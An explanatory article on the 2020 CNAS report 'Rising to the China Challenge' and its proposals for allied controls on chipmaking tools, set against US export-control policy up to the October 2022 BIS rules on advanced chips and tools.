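# "Rising to the China Challenge": the 2020 CNAS report on technology and export controls, and US policy since

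## How Congress came to commission the report, and what it argued

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of American strategy in the Indo-Pacific. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it as *Rising to the China Challenge* on 28 January 2020. Most of its nearly 100 recommendations concern matters such as air bases, trade agreements and diplomatic staffing. It is relevant to AI policy mainly because it recommends that the United States work with its allies to broadly restrict sales to China of the machines that make computer chips. *Rising to the China Challenge* calls this "among the most important actions the United States can take" to protect its edge in artificial intelligence.

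Training AI systems takes enormous numbers of calculations on advanced chips, so a country that can neither buy nor make these chips is at a disadvantage. Controls on chips and chipmaking tools later became the main US means of holding back Chinese AI, so the 2020 report's few paragraphs on them matter more than their length suggests.

### From a defence bill to a think tank

The Trump administration declared in its January 2018 National Defense Strategy that competition between states had replaced terrorism as the main concern of American national security. Congress approved of this shift but worried about how it would be carried out. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote in its summary of that year's defence bill that "much of the hardest work remains" in turning the strategy into detailed policy.

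The bill became Congress's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018). The House approved the final text by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 5515)* (2019), and Donald Trump signed it on 13 August 2018. In section 1254, Congress told the Pentagon to commission a study from an independent group. Congress wanted to know which geopolitical conditions, "including any change in economic and political relations", the US military needed in the region to defend forward, keep its access and bases, and build alliances, according to the text quoted by Inside Defense, a trade news service. The phrase about economic relations allowed the study to go well beyond military access to ports and runways.

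The senators who oversaw the work wanted it to cover more than defence. When CNAS (2019) announced on 25 September 2019 that the Pentagon had chosen it to do the study, Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, complained of a "lopsided approach" to Asia that leaned on defence ties. He said he expected the study to cover diplomacy, economics, trade and technology. James Inhofe, the Republican chairman, asked for much the same.

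CNAS (2019) announced the report's delivery to the Pentagon on 6 December, ten weeks later. Defence officials were to analyse it and send it to the armed services and foreign affairs committees of both chambers, and CNAS published it at the end of January 2020. The PDF is dated December 2019, when the report was delivered, so it is cited both as a 2020 CNAS publication and as Ratner, Kliman and colleagues (2019), *Rising to the China Challenge*. Ely Ratner, then director of studies at CNAS, led the thirteen authors. Between them they had worked for Presidents George W. Bush, Obama and Trump, and several later served under Joe Biden. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the views are the authors' own.

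### Chips, tools and the rules on selling them

Engineers design a chip with specialised software. A factory called a foundry, often working for other companies, then builds it layer by layer on a disc of silicon, using machines that deposit thin films, etch them and measure the result. The hardest step is lithography, in which a machine prints the circuit pattern with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older generation, and the most advanced of them use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them. A foundry without EUV can still print fairly fine features by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but this costs more and produces more faulty chips.

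Ratner and his co-authors call these machines semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), also known as chipmaking tools. They put the combined share of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands at 90 percent of the world market. The three governments could therefore close most of that market to a buyer by acting together, while restrictions by only one of them would mainly send the buyer to other suppliers.

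An export control bans a sale abroad or requires a government licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods (those with both civil and military uses). BIS can control a product whoever buys it, a use such as weapons development, or sales to a particular buyer. It can put a foreign organisation on the Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send that organisation specified American items. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can also control goods that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment, so a chip from a Taiwanese foundry may fall under US law, though the rule was still fairly narrow in 2019.

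US allies have their own export controls. Forty-two states, including the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, agree on common lists of sensitive goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, and each applies the lists through its own laws. The group is poorly suited to settling contentious issues quickly because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

A foreign buyer can also get technology by acquiring the company that owns it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of several government departments, therefore reviews foreign investments for security risks, which is called inbound screening. In 2019 the United States had no comparable system for outbound investment, meaning American money going into Chinese technology firms.

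The act that ordered the study also rewrote the laws on export controls and foreign investment review. Its Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave export controls a permanent legal basis. The previous statute, from 1979, had expired in 2001, and since then presidents had used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), also part of the act, extended CFIUS review beyond takeovers to some minority stakes, such as those in firms that hold critical technology or sensitive personal data. So by the time CNAS started work, the executive branch already had the legal authority to impose most of the export controls that "Rising to the China Challenge" would recommend. The report had to supply a reason to use that authority and a target for it.

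### What governments were already doing in 2019

At the time, the US restricted exports to specific organisations by name. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, on the Entity List, and in June it added five supercomputing organisations with links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Ratner and colleagues wanted more listings of this kind, but they also saw that a civilian organisation with close military ties could lawfully keep buying American products until the US government listed it. This mattered because China was pursuing "military-civil fusion", a policy of pooling technology between civilian firms and the armed forces.

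The most important restriction on chipmaking tools came from the Dutch government, which had licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a customer in China. American officials lobbied against the sale, and in 2019 the Dutch let the licence lapse. The machine was never shipped, though DUV machines still went to Chinese foundries. Joint control of advanced chipmaking tools had gone little further than this one unrenewed licence, which had no published rule behind it.

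### The case for a harder competition

Ratner had developed the report's premise two years earlier with Kurt Campbell, a former diplomat and co-founder of CNAS. Their essay "The China Reckoning", published in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 February 2018, argued that administrations of both parties had overrated their power to change China. According to the summary in ChinaFile's *Is American Policy toward China Due for a ‘Reckoning’?*, they wanted Washington to drop the idea that economic liberalisation would bring political openness. Two days after the essay appeared, Ratner gave the House Armed Services Committee written testimony under the title later used for the report, *Rising to the China Challenge*. Ratner (2018) told the committee that the United States was, on balance, losing the competition with China. He asked Congress to modernise CFIUS in coordination with allies, because otherwise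 China could get from other advanced economies what America withheld. The same reasoning underlies the case for multilateral controls on chipmaking tools. Ratner (2019) gave the Senate the same assessment of the competition the following January.

Many people disputed Campbell and Ratner's account of the history. In a published exchange, *Did America Get China Wrong?* (Wang, Roy and colleagues, 2018), the former ambassador J. Stapleton Roy denied that engagement had ever been meant to remake China in America's image, and thought it had served US interests well. Joseph Nye, who had supervised the Pentagon's East Asia strategy review in 1994, recalled that containment had no support in the region then and that treating China as an enemy would have made it one. Campbell and Ratner answered that they had explicitly ruled out trying to isolate or weaken China, and had meant to start a debate rather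 than prescribe policy.

The CNAS study made the policy recommendations, and they make that answer somewhat harder to accept. Denying Chinese foundries the machines they need to catch up looks a lot like weakening China in one industry. CNAS would say that the aim is to sustain an American advantage, but in a two-sided race it is hard to see the practical difference.

"Rising to the China Challenge" is based on six principles. Ratner and his colleagues wanted competition with China to be an organising principle of American foreign policy, even if that meant hard trade-offs in other regions. They wanted the United States to compete in every field at once, reasoning that technology drives economic and military power and that economic weight influences security decisions. They expected the outcome to depend most on America's own competitiveness, so they called for more research funding, better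 education and more skilled immigrants. They also wanted to win over allies and partners, and to write new rules for the region because they believed the postwar ones had failed to restrain China. Finally, they warned that there was "no easy way out" and that relations would have to get tenser before they could become stable.

From these principles the authors derived recommendations in seven areas: military deterrence, technology, economic power, diplomacy, ideology and narrative, digital freedom, and talent.

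The technology proposals in "Rising to the China Challenge" depend most on its view of allies. The report argued that aiming for uncontested dominance was "no longer viable" because China's market and military had grown too large for the United States to counter alone. It also argued that an openly anti-China alliance would fail, since countries in the region see China as both an economic opportunity and a permanent neighbor. American technology restrictions would achieve little by themselves if China could buy the same technology from other advanced economies, so the report proposed joint controls and a technology grouping of democracies.

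"Rising to the China Challenge" argues for "selective decoupling" rather than a full split between the US and Chinese economies. Its recommendations mostly fit that phrase: targeted tariffs, rare controls on chips themselves, more visas for skilled workers, and broad restrictions only on chipmaking tools. The report acknowledges that even these measures would reduce efficiency and openness. In a remark reposted by the consultancy WestExec, Ratner called for "an honest conversation" about accepting more cost and more risk.

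"Rising to the China Challenge" does not explain how two of its statements about AI fit together. Its technology chapter opens by describing China as level with or ahead of the United States in AI, but a few pages later it says that controls on chipmaking tools would protect America's competitive edge in AI. The statements are compatible if that edge lies in hardware, and the report does stress the American lead in chip design.

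### How readers took it in early 2020

The press release from CNAS (2020) carried praise from both Inhofe and Reed, who called the study a "blueprint for smarter solutions". Their praise is weak evidence of influence because their committee had asked for the work, but it does show that neither party's leading member objected to a study that went far beyond bases and runways. Stars and Stripes' *US must revamp post-WWII order in Indo-Pacific to curb China ambitions* (2020), a news story for a largely military readership, led with the study's call for new regional rules and institutions.

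Nikolas Gvosdev, a professor at the US Naval War College, read the report as an effort to build a coalition at home. In *Hybrid Narratives and Competing with China* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2020), he classed its tone as "restorationist", his label for the wish to restore America's traditional leadership abroad, and found that it largely followed the usual think-tank approach. But he was struck by how it also appealed to other audiences. For readers who cared about climate, it covered resilience and energy; for those who cared about values, it covered human rights and a closer community of democracies; and for the "America First" camp, it explicitly linked Asia policy to economic interests at home. He also saw limits to its appeal, since neither the libertarian Cato Institute nor the left-wing Institute for Policy Studies would ever have written a report that assumed a forward American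 role in Asia was desirable.

*Mismanaging the Challenge* (2020), published in Responsible Statecraft on 10 February, attacked that assumption. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. The review called the study a "clarion call" for total cold war and complained that it demanded more of everything without considering what this would cost or how China would respond. For example, the study sought to avoid provoking Beijing over Taiwan, yet recommended exercises with Taiwan's military. The review also argued that Asian partners had made clear they would not take sides, and that China would most likely respond by arming faster, so the policy would create the threat it was supposed to meet.

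Some of this criticism is unfair. Ratner and colleagues had said plainly that their programme would be expensive, that Beijing would probably retaliate on some issues, and that partners would not join an anti-China bloc. They also proposed cooperation on climate, public health and nonproliferation, and detailed talks with Beijing about the future of AI. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the reviewer's claim that any American interest in cooperation was "an anathema" to them. They answered the charge of a self-fulfilling prophecy by arguing that American weakness was the greater danger. In their view, a continued loss of advantage would tempt China into assertiveness and make conflict more likely, whereas a stronger United States could bring about a new balance, provided it was "sophisticated enough to avoid a counterproductive rivalry".

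Much depends on that proviso, and here the reviewer had a point. "Rising to the China Challenge" acknowledged that there would be costs and expected retaliation, but it did not estimate the costs or work out what form the retaliation would take. The objection applies fairly strongly to controls on chipmaking tools, though neither Gvosdev nor Responsible Statecraft mentioned them. The report named one cost of these controls, the loss of Chinese sales revenue that American toolmakers might otherwise have put into research, and proposed federal money to help fill the gap. It did not consider whether China, once refused the tools, would learn to build them itself.

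## What the report recommended on chips, export controls, alliances and investment

The argument for restricting chipmaking tools takes up four paragraphs of the 2020 report and a few endnotes. China bought most of its chips abroad and was building up its own production to end that dependence. Ratner and his co-authors argued that it could not do this without foreign machines. If the United States and its allies placed "broad restrictions" on selling those machines to China, Chinese foundries would advance more slowly and the United States would keep its lead in AI hardware.

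### Why an American ban would not be enough

The report's figure of 90 percent for the combined American, Japanese and Dutch share of the tool market comes from John VerWey, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission. VerWey (2019), in *What’s Causing U.S. Semiconductor Equipment Production and Exports to Grow?*, found that companies headquartered in the United States had 47 percent of the $37 billion market in 2016, those in Japan had 30 percent and those in the Netherlands had 17 percent. These shares total 94 percent, slightly more than the report's figure.

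An American ban would have covered less than half of this market, and much less for some machines. VerWey (2019), in *The Health and Competitiveness of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industry*, listed the main suppliers of each kind:

| Tool | Largest supplier and its share | Next largest |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography (prints the pattern) | ASML, Netherlands, about 75% | Canon and Nikon, Japan |
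| Chemical vapour deposition (adds thin films) | Applied Materials, US, just over 50% | Lam Research, US; Tokyo Electron, Japan |
| Etching (removes material) | Lam Research, US, about 60% | Tokyo Electron, Japan; Applied Materials, US |
| Process control (measures and inspects) | KLA-Tencor, US, about 55% | not listed |

The lithography row lists no American company. If the United States had acted alone, Chinese foundries could have kept buying whatever ASML, Canon and Nikon would sell them, unless Washington extended its rules to foreign machines. They could have bought deposition and etching machines from Tokyo Electron. VerWey quotes a January 2019 comment to the Commerce Department in which Lam Research said that controls imposed only by the United States would not stop foreign companies from developing comparable products. Lam had a financial interest, but the government's own experience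 supported its argument. In 2016 BIS dropped its controls on one type of etching machine because buyers could easily get it elsewhere, "particularly in China".

If China already had its own supply of that etching machine in 2016, its need for imported tools varied a good deal by machine. The need was acute in lithography and weaker in at least part of etching. Even a perfect agreement among allies would have hurt China more at some steps of production than at others, but "Rising to the China Challenge" treated tools as a single market.

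"Rising to the China Challenge" recommended that South Korea and Singapore join the controls along with Japan and the Netherlands, but it didn't explain why. One possible reason is that, by VerWey's figures, Singapore shipped 10 percent of the world's chipmaking tool exports between 2014 and 2018 and South Korea 9 percent, although none of the ten largest toolmakers had its headquarters in either country. Controls in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands alone might have missed those machines.

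*Rising to the China Challenge* does not specify which types of machine or generations of chip "broad" covers, so it is unclear whether this meant stopping sales of older DUV lithography machines or only the most advanced equipment. A year later, Saif Khan of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, made a fuller version of the same case in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021). He put EUV and the most advanced DUV machines at the top of his list of items to control, and added some of the materials and software that chip factories need.

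The 2020 report also has no plan for what to do if allies refused to join. It recommended imposing American restrictions while talks with allies were under way, so American companies could have lost the Chinese market while their Japanese and Dutch rivals were still selling there. Those rivals had a lot to lose by joining in, because China bought 29 percent of the world's tool imports between 2014 and 2018, more than any other country, and its annual purchases nearly tripled over the period to $30.6 billion. The report proposed no compensation for allied governments that gave up this business. Khan did see the problem, and suggested using public research money partly to persuade allies to join.

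### The cost to American toolmakers

Ratner and his co-authors called the research money that American toolmakers would lose along with their Chinese sales "a necessary expense", and said the government could make up for some of it by spending more on next-generation chip design, fabrication and packaging.

VerWey's figures allow a rough check on that reply. The United States exported $4.4 billion of chipmaking tools to China in 2018, and the leading American toolmakers spent between 10 and 15 percent of their sales on research. At that rate, losing all of those exports would have cut research by about $440 million to $660 million a year. American companies also build machines abroad, so they had more sales at risk than the export figure includes. If they supplied 47 percent of China's imported tools, the same as their share of the world market, the research at risk would have been between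 $1.4 billion and $2.2 billion a year. Both estimates are small compared with the general increase of roughly $100 billion a year in federal research spending that the report proposed.

So there would have been enough money, but it might not have reached the companies that lost sales. The report's list of fields to fund does not mention tools, though "fabrication" may be meant to include them. Grants also could not replace lost customers, because toolmakers develop their machines in close collaboration with the chipmakers that use them. VerWey warned that controls could cut American firms off from such partnerships. Above all, if Japanese or Dutch companies picked up the lost orders, they would have had more to spend on research just as their American competitors had less. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a later study from CSIS, another Washington think tank, makes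 this objection at length. The 2020 report's reply is therefore fairly good if allies join the controls, but rather weak if they do not.

### Restricting tools but selling chips

The report recommended nearly the opposite for chips themselves. It said controls on these "should be rare and targeted", and gave as an example the action against Huawei and a handful of companies linked to the Chinese military. Under this approach, an ordinary Chinese company could keep buying American chips, including those used for AI.

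According to an endnote that gives most of the reasoning, China's reliance on foreign chips is "a major source of strategic leverage", and the decision to blacklist Huawei and other firms had made China keener to produce its own. Each ban on chips therefore reduces that leverage, while a ban on chipmaking tools should preserve it, since a country that cannot make good chips has to keep buying them. Earlier, when the US government barred Intel from shipping certain processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China turned to a domestic supplier and had the fastest computer in the world in less than a year and a half, according to a comment from CSET that VerWey quotes.

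This strategy is coherent, but it does less for America's position in AI than the report implies. A Chinese AI developer that can buy all the foreign chips it wants loses nothing when a Chinese foundry is refused a lithography machine. Tool controls only preserve the option of cutting off chips later, and the report does not say when the United States should do so. Khan was more definite, recommending that chips be sold freely for peaceful commercial purposes but blocked for the Chinese military, for supercomputing organisations and for uses that threaten security or human rights. CNAS's publications have since moved further. *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) still treats chipmaking tools as a source of lasting leverage, but it also calls strong controls on exports of advanced AI chips "essential".

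The endnote's reasoning, that refusing to sell China chips made it keener to make its own, should also apply to chipmaking tools. *Rising to the China Challenge* could have answered that tools are much harder to copy, which the evidence at the time supported. Khan reported that 65 percent of an early round of Chinese chip subsidies went to factories and only 8 percent to tools and materials, and CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* found "serious weaknesses" among Chinese toolmakers. But those weaknesses came partly from neglect, and might not last once the Chinese government started spending more on tools.

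### Making chips and paying for research

US companies held about half of the world market in chip design but relied on foreign factories to make most of the chips. Taiwan alone accounted for more than 70 percent of production by foundries that make chips only for other companies, and "Rising to the China Challenge" described the island as a target for Chinese hackers and a possible site of war. The report recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies develop trusted suppliers, whose chips an adversary could not tamper with or easily cut off. These agencies buy too few chips to keep their own foundry in business, so the report proposed partnerships with private companies, covering every stage from design to testing.

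"Rising to the China Challenge" called bringing commercial chip production back to the United States "prohibitively expensive even with potential government subsidies", because a new foundry cost between $10 billion and $20 billion. Congress disagreed in 2022 and subsidized domestic production through the CHIPS and Science Act. The report favored an international consortium that would share the cost of new foundries among allies, starting with the United States, Japan and the Netherlands because they led in chipmaking tools. That was an odd choice of founders, since the companies with the most experience of running advanced foundries were TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, and neither government was on the initial list.

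"Rising to the China Challenge" also cautioned against industrial policy that "picks winners and losers", and favored spending on research instead. Federal research spending had fallen from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 1976 to around 0.7 percent in 2018, and the report recommended returning it to 1.2 percent. It also recommended raising total public and private research spending from 2.8 percent of GDP in 2017 to 4 percent by 2030. South Korea and Israel already spent more than 4.5 percent. Federal money would have covered less than half of the increase, so private companies would have had to spend roughly another 0.7 percent of GDP. The report proposed tax incentives to encourage them, but did not estimate the cost.

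For AI, "Rising to the China Challenge" recommended that the government release more high-quality datasets and pay for more cloud computing for university researchers, who cannot match the budgets of technology companies. It also recommended that Congress raise the cap on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers and remove it for people with advanced degrees. About 199,000 people applied for 85,000 places in 2018.

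### Surveillance, the military and Huawei

The report's other proposed export controls depended on who the buyer was or what the buyer would do with the product. One was a new end-use control, under which the Commerce Department would restrict important American products, and foreign-made ones developed by American companies, if the buyer in China meant to use them for surveillance, cyberespionage, domestic security work or human rights abuses. Ratner and his co-authors expected exporters to need new compliance procedures, and wanted the department to consult them through a full rulemaking process.

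Such a rule works only if someone can find out what happens to a product after it arrives. VerWey cites US government studies from 2002 and 2008 that cast doubt on officials' ability to confirm that chipmaking tools sent to China were used as declared. Cameras and software would presumably be harder to track than machines installed in a factory, a problem the report does not address.

Listing organisations by name avoids some of this trouble, because the exporter only has to check the buyer. "Rising to the China Challenge" urged the Commerce and Defense departments to compile a long public list of companies linked to the PLA, update it regularly and add those companies to the Entity List. It cited a count by C4ADS, a nonprofit data-analysis group, of more than 13,000 American shipments to such companies between 2014 and 2019. More than 7,400 of those shipments included potentially sensitive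 dual-use technologies. The report also opposed temporary exemptions for American firms that dealt with Chinese technology companies already listed for their part in the repression of Uighurs in Xinjiang. It recommended denying access to the US market and financial system to Chinese firms that stole American technology by any means, including through corporate insiders.

The 2019 rules stopped most American-made equipment from reaching Huawei, but American and multinational firms could still sell it goods that were not of US origin, and it went on building 5G mobile networks. "Rising to the China Challenge" proposed extending the ban on 5G network parts to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies, after consultations. It judged Huawei's phones and tablets less dangerous, so it asked the Commerce Department to weigh each licence for them against the cost to American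 suppliers. The 5G proposal would have applied American law well beyond American territory, which is in tension with the report's emphasis on winning allies over.

### A club of democracies, and rare earths

To coordinate all this, Ratner and his co-authors wanted the United States to found a group of advanced democracies. Its core members would include Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They would work together on research, supply chains, technical standards, export controls and resistance to the repressive use of technology. In an endnote, Ratner and his co-authors credit Anja Manuel with a similar idea, the "Tech 10", which she proposed in June 2019.

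"Rising to the China Challenge" does not say how the group would make decisions or whether they would be binding. This matters because the group was meant to agree on export controls, where the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule causes delay. The list of members also fits the chip industry poorly. It leaves out Taiwan, where most contract chipmaking takes place, and Singapore, which the report recommended including in the tool controls, while several of the countries it names had little to do with chipmaking tools. A small group of tool suppliers would have had fewer interests to reconcile. The report's passage on tools in effect describes such a group but does not propose a formal institution for it.

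American export controls can make it harder for Americans to take part in the international bodies where engineers from competing companies set technical standards, such as those for 5G networks. The controls cover know-how as well as goods, so an American who explains a design in a room with Huawei's engineers may need a licence. The report recommended an explicit exemption so that Americans could take part even when blacklisted Chinese organisations were present. Low American participation was a reasonable concern, since China had made 59 percent of the submissions on security in the main 5G standards process in 2018, compared with 10 percent from the United States.

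"Rising to the China Challenge" also called for "detailed discussions with Beijing over the future of artificial intelligence". It cited statements of AI principles by several Chinese organisations, which resembled Western ones, as a sign that norms could spread. It proposed no agenda for the talks and did not address whether China would want to discuss AI with a country that was trying to hold back its chip industry.

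China supplied 80 percent of American imports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, missile guidance and fighter aircraft, in 2018, and had at least 85 percent of the world's processing capacity. This gave it the kind of leverage over the United States that the report's recommendations on chipmaking tools were meant to give the United States over China. "Rising to the China Challenge" recommended new mines and processing plants in the United States and in friendly countries such as Australia, more recycling, and research into substitutes. These recommendations come directly after the ones on chipmaking tools, but the report did not discuss whether China might respond to limits on the tools by withholding rare earths, even though its endnotes cite a news story about rare earths as a bargaining chip.

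### Investment

The report covers investment in much less detail. Its technology chapter goes no further than calling recent laws on investment screening and export controls "a good start" that the government must follow through on. Neither that chapter nor the pages on the defence industry mention CFIUS, and the 2018 law that expanded its powers appears only in an endnote about the FBI's workload.

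This silence is understandable for inbound investment, since Congress had recently reformed the system. VerWey thought the new law had effectively ruled out Chinese takeovers of American chip companies for the foreseeable future. But the 2020 report does not repeat Ratner's earlier call for coordination with allies. It does not recommend that they screen Chinese investment or that the new grouping of democracies take on the task. A Chinese company that could not buy an American toolmaker might still try to buy a European one. Khan later recommended that allies tighten their rules along with the United States.

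The concrete proposals concern financial transparency. Ratner and his co-authors wanted Congress to make companies disclose their real owners when they are founded, so that China could not use anonymous front companies to buy American technology. Disclosure would also help exporters recognise blacklisted customers. They also supported a pending bill to remove from American stock exchanges any foreign company that did not meet US audit and disclosure rules within three years. The Chinese government was blocking the release of full audit reports for some of its companies.

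Delisting would protect American investors from companies whose accounts nobody can check, but it would not stop American money from reaching a Chinese chipmaker that had good accounts or had never sold shares in New York. The report does not propose screening outbound investment, so an American fund could still have financed a Chinese company trying to build the machines that the report wanted to keep out of China. The report comes closest to addressing this when it says that a public list of PLA-linked companies would make it "riskier to invest" in firms that work with the Chinese military.

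## How US policy from 2020 to January 2025 compared with the report

In May 2020, less than four months after CNAS published the report, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on Huawei to certain goods made abroad. Until then, a Taiwanese foundry could lawfully make chips to Huawei's designs, even on American machines. To stop this, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) widened the foreign direct product rule, so that a seller needed a licence if it knew the goods were going to Huawei or a listed affiliate. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2020), the rule covered goods made with certain chipmaking machines on the US control list, even if the machines were outside the United States.

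Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed. BIS closed that gap on 17 August with a final rule, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). The rule applied whenever Huawei was a party to the sale or the item would go into something Huawei made or ordered. BIS also listed 38 more affiliates, bringing the total to 153 Huawei entities.

"Rising to the China Challenge" had recommended this kind of pressure on Huawei's 5G equipment, but more caution over phones and tablets. The August rule covered phones as well, although the Commerce Department later licensed some sales, such as Qualcomm's older 4G phone chips. In line with one of the report's smaller proposals, BIS let companies share less sensitive technology with the listed Huawei firms in standards bodies without a licence. The report had not suggested another feature of the Huawei rules,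 which let foundries keep their American chipmaking tools but gave Washington a say over which customers they could supply.

### SMIC and the laws of late 2020

On 18 December 2020 the Department of Commerce put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on the Entity List, citing military-civil fusion and SMIC's dealings with military industry. The licensing policy was milder than the announcement suggested, and fell far short of broad restrictions on selling chipmaking tools to China. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the department would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below (smaller numbers mean newer generations), and would judge everything else case by case. Many deposition and etching machines can make several generations of chip, so few are uniquely required for the newest. SMIC was mostly making older chips at the time, and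 an official quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2020) called the measure "a forward-looking technology redline".

Trump went further than the report on investment. His order of 12 November 2020 barred Americans from investing in companies that the Pentagon had named as Chinese military companies (Thompson Hine, 2020). The Pentagon soon added SMIC to its list. Unlike the list that the report had proposed, the Pentagon's list did not trigger export controls by itself.

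Congress passed two of the report's financial proposals within a fortnight of each other. Both bills were already before Congress when the report came out. Trump signed the delisting bill, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, on 18 December 2020. The Corporate Transparency Act, part of the 2021 defence act, made many companies report their real owners to the Treasury. But the register was closed to the public, so it gave exporters little of the help in checking customers that Ratner and colleagues had expected.

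The 2021 defence act also authorised several chip programmes but initially provided no money for them. Two, Pentagon partnerships with private chipmakers and a fund for joint work with allies, resembled the report's proposals. A third would subsidise new factories in the United States, which the report had described as too expensive.

### Subsidies and technology councils

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, about $11 billion for chip research and a 25 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing. It also set aside $500 million, about one percent of its chip spending, for work with foreign partners. This was the closest the act came to the international foundry consortium that the report proposed.

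The report had been right about the price of a foundry but too pessimistic about who would pay. In December 2022 TSMC announced a second factory in Phoenix (Atlantic Council, *US China Semiconductor Standoff*, 2023). By 2024 it planned to spend more than $65 billion there, and the government had agreed to contribute $6.6 billion in grants, roughly a tenth of the total, which was expensive but not prohibitive. It was less certain that Washington could keep paying. A National Defense University paper (2024) listed price competitiveness among the weaknesses of American production and predicted that taxpayers would tire of unending subsidies.

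The law's research provisions were closer to the report, but Congress did not fund most of the large increases they authorised for science agencies. The National Science Foundation received about $9 billion for 2024, compared with an authorised $15.6 billion.

"Rising to the China Challenge" recommended a grouping of democracies. The Biden administration instead worked through several smaller bodies. The US–EU Trade and Technology Council, launched in June 2021, had working groups on export controls, investment screening and standards. It included France, Germany and the Netherlands through the EU, but left out Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, all of which the report had proposed as core members. The administration dealt with Japan and Australia through the Quad, which also includes India, and proposed separate chip talks with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. None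 of these bodies could bind its members, and American officials negotiated over chipmaking tools directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

BIS's rules of October 2022 came closest to the report's main proposal, on tools, and departed furthest from its advice on chips.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the main rule, required a licence to send a chip to China if it met two conditions. One was the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large AI systems on thousands of chips at once. BIS set this threshold at 600 gigabytes a second, adding both directions together. The other was computing performance:

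trillions of operations per second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Chips usually run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying the speed by the number of bits makes different designs roughly comparable. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second.

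The rule also applied to chips that foreign foundries made with American technology. Most of these chips came from Taiwan, so the rule would have achieved little without that provision. BIS would presume denial for most license applications, whether the Chinese buyer was military or civilian.

Other parts were more targeted, like the chip controls the report had favoured. Some less powerful chips needed a licence if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer, which BIS defined as a system capable of at least 100 quadrillion high-precision operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS also tightened the limits on foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including supercomputing centres and surveillance companies such as SenseTime and Dahua.

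For chipmaking tools, BIS combined a short list of machines with a much wider rule about use. The listed machines needed a licence for any destination in China. In addition, almost any item under US jurisdiction needed one if the seller knew it would help to make chips at a factory producing advanced types. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS gave the thresholds:

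| Type of chip | Level at which the controls applied |
|---|---|
| Logic (processors) | 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors |
| DRAM (working memory) | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |
| NAND (storage) | 128 layers or more |

BIS would presume denial of licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by American and allied companies. It also required licences for items that would help China develop or produce its own chipmaking tools, to make it harder for China to replace the foreign machines. The 2020 report had not discussed the possibility that China would respond by replacing them.

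A Dutch or Japanese machine with no relevant American content could still fall outside these provisions, so BIS also restricted what Americans could do. US citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to ship such machines to an advanced Chinese factory, arrange the shipment or service them afterwards. As first written, the rule could stop an American engineer employed by a Dutch toolmaker from repairing a Dutch machine in Shanghai.

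The legal argument for this was somewhat strained. The 2018 export control law allows BIS to restrict Americans' support for nuclear weapons, missiles and certain other military programmes, but the restrictions had generally applied only when a person knew of the connection. BIS argued that military-civil fusion made the connection hard to detect, and that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. It therefore gave public notice that Americans needed a licence to help make the chips, even if nobody could establish how the chips would be used. The CNAS report had not proposed any similar restriction.

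BIS's workload estimates suggest that the rules focused more on chips than on the tools to make them. It expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year for chips and the computers containing them, and only about 80 for listed tools, chip factories and Americans' activities combined. The number of applications is an imperfect measure, because a single application for tools may cover very expensive machines. Still, a government following the report would have expected few applications for chips.

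The report had advised keeping chip restrictions in reserve as leverage, but BIS cut off the best chips at the same time as it restricted the tools. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* recounts that national security adviser Jake Sullivan had rejected the earlier "sliding scale" approach in a speech on 16 September. Under that approach, the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, whereas Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible. The law firm Covington (2022) called the new approach "technology containment". That description fits poorly with Campbell and Ratner's assurance in 2018 that they did not want to isolate or weaken China.

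### Persuading the Dutch and the Japanese

BIS described the controls as unilateral and said it would replace them if a multilateral regime adopted its own. It had "briefed and consulted" allies beforehand, but none acted at the same time. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said the United States had been willing to go alone "as a down payment" while it talked to allies, according to The Diplomat (2023). The report had recommended a similar approach, with American restrictions in parallel with diplomacy.

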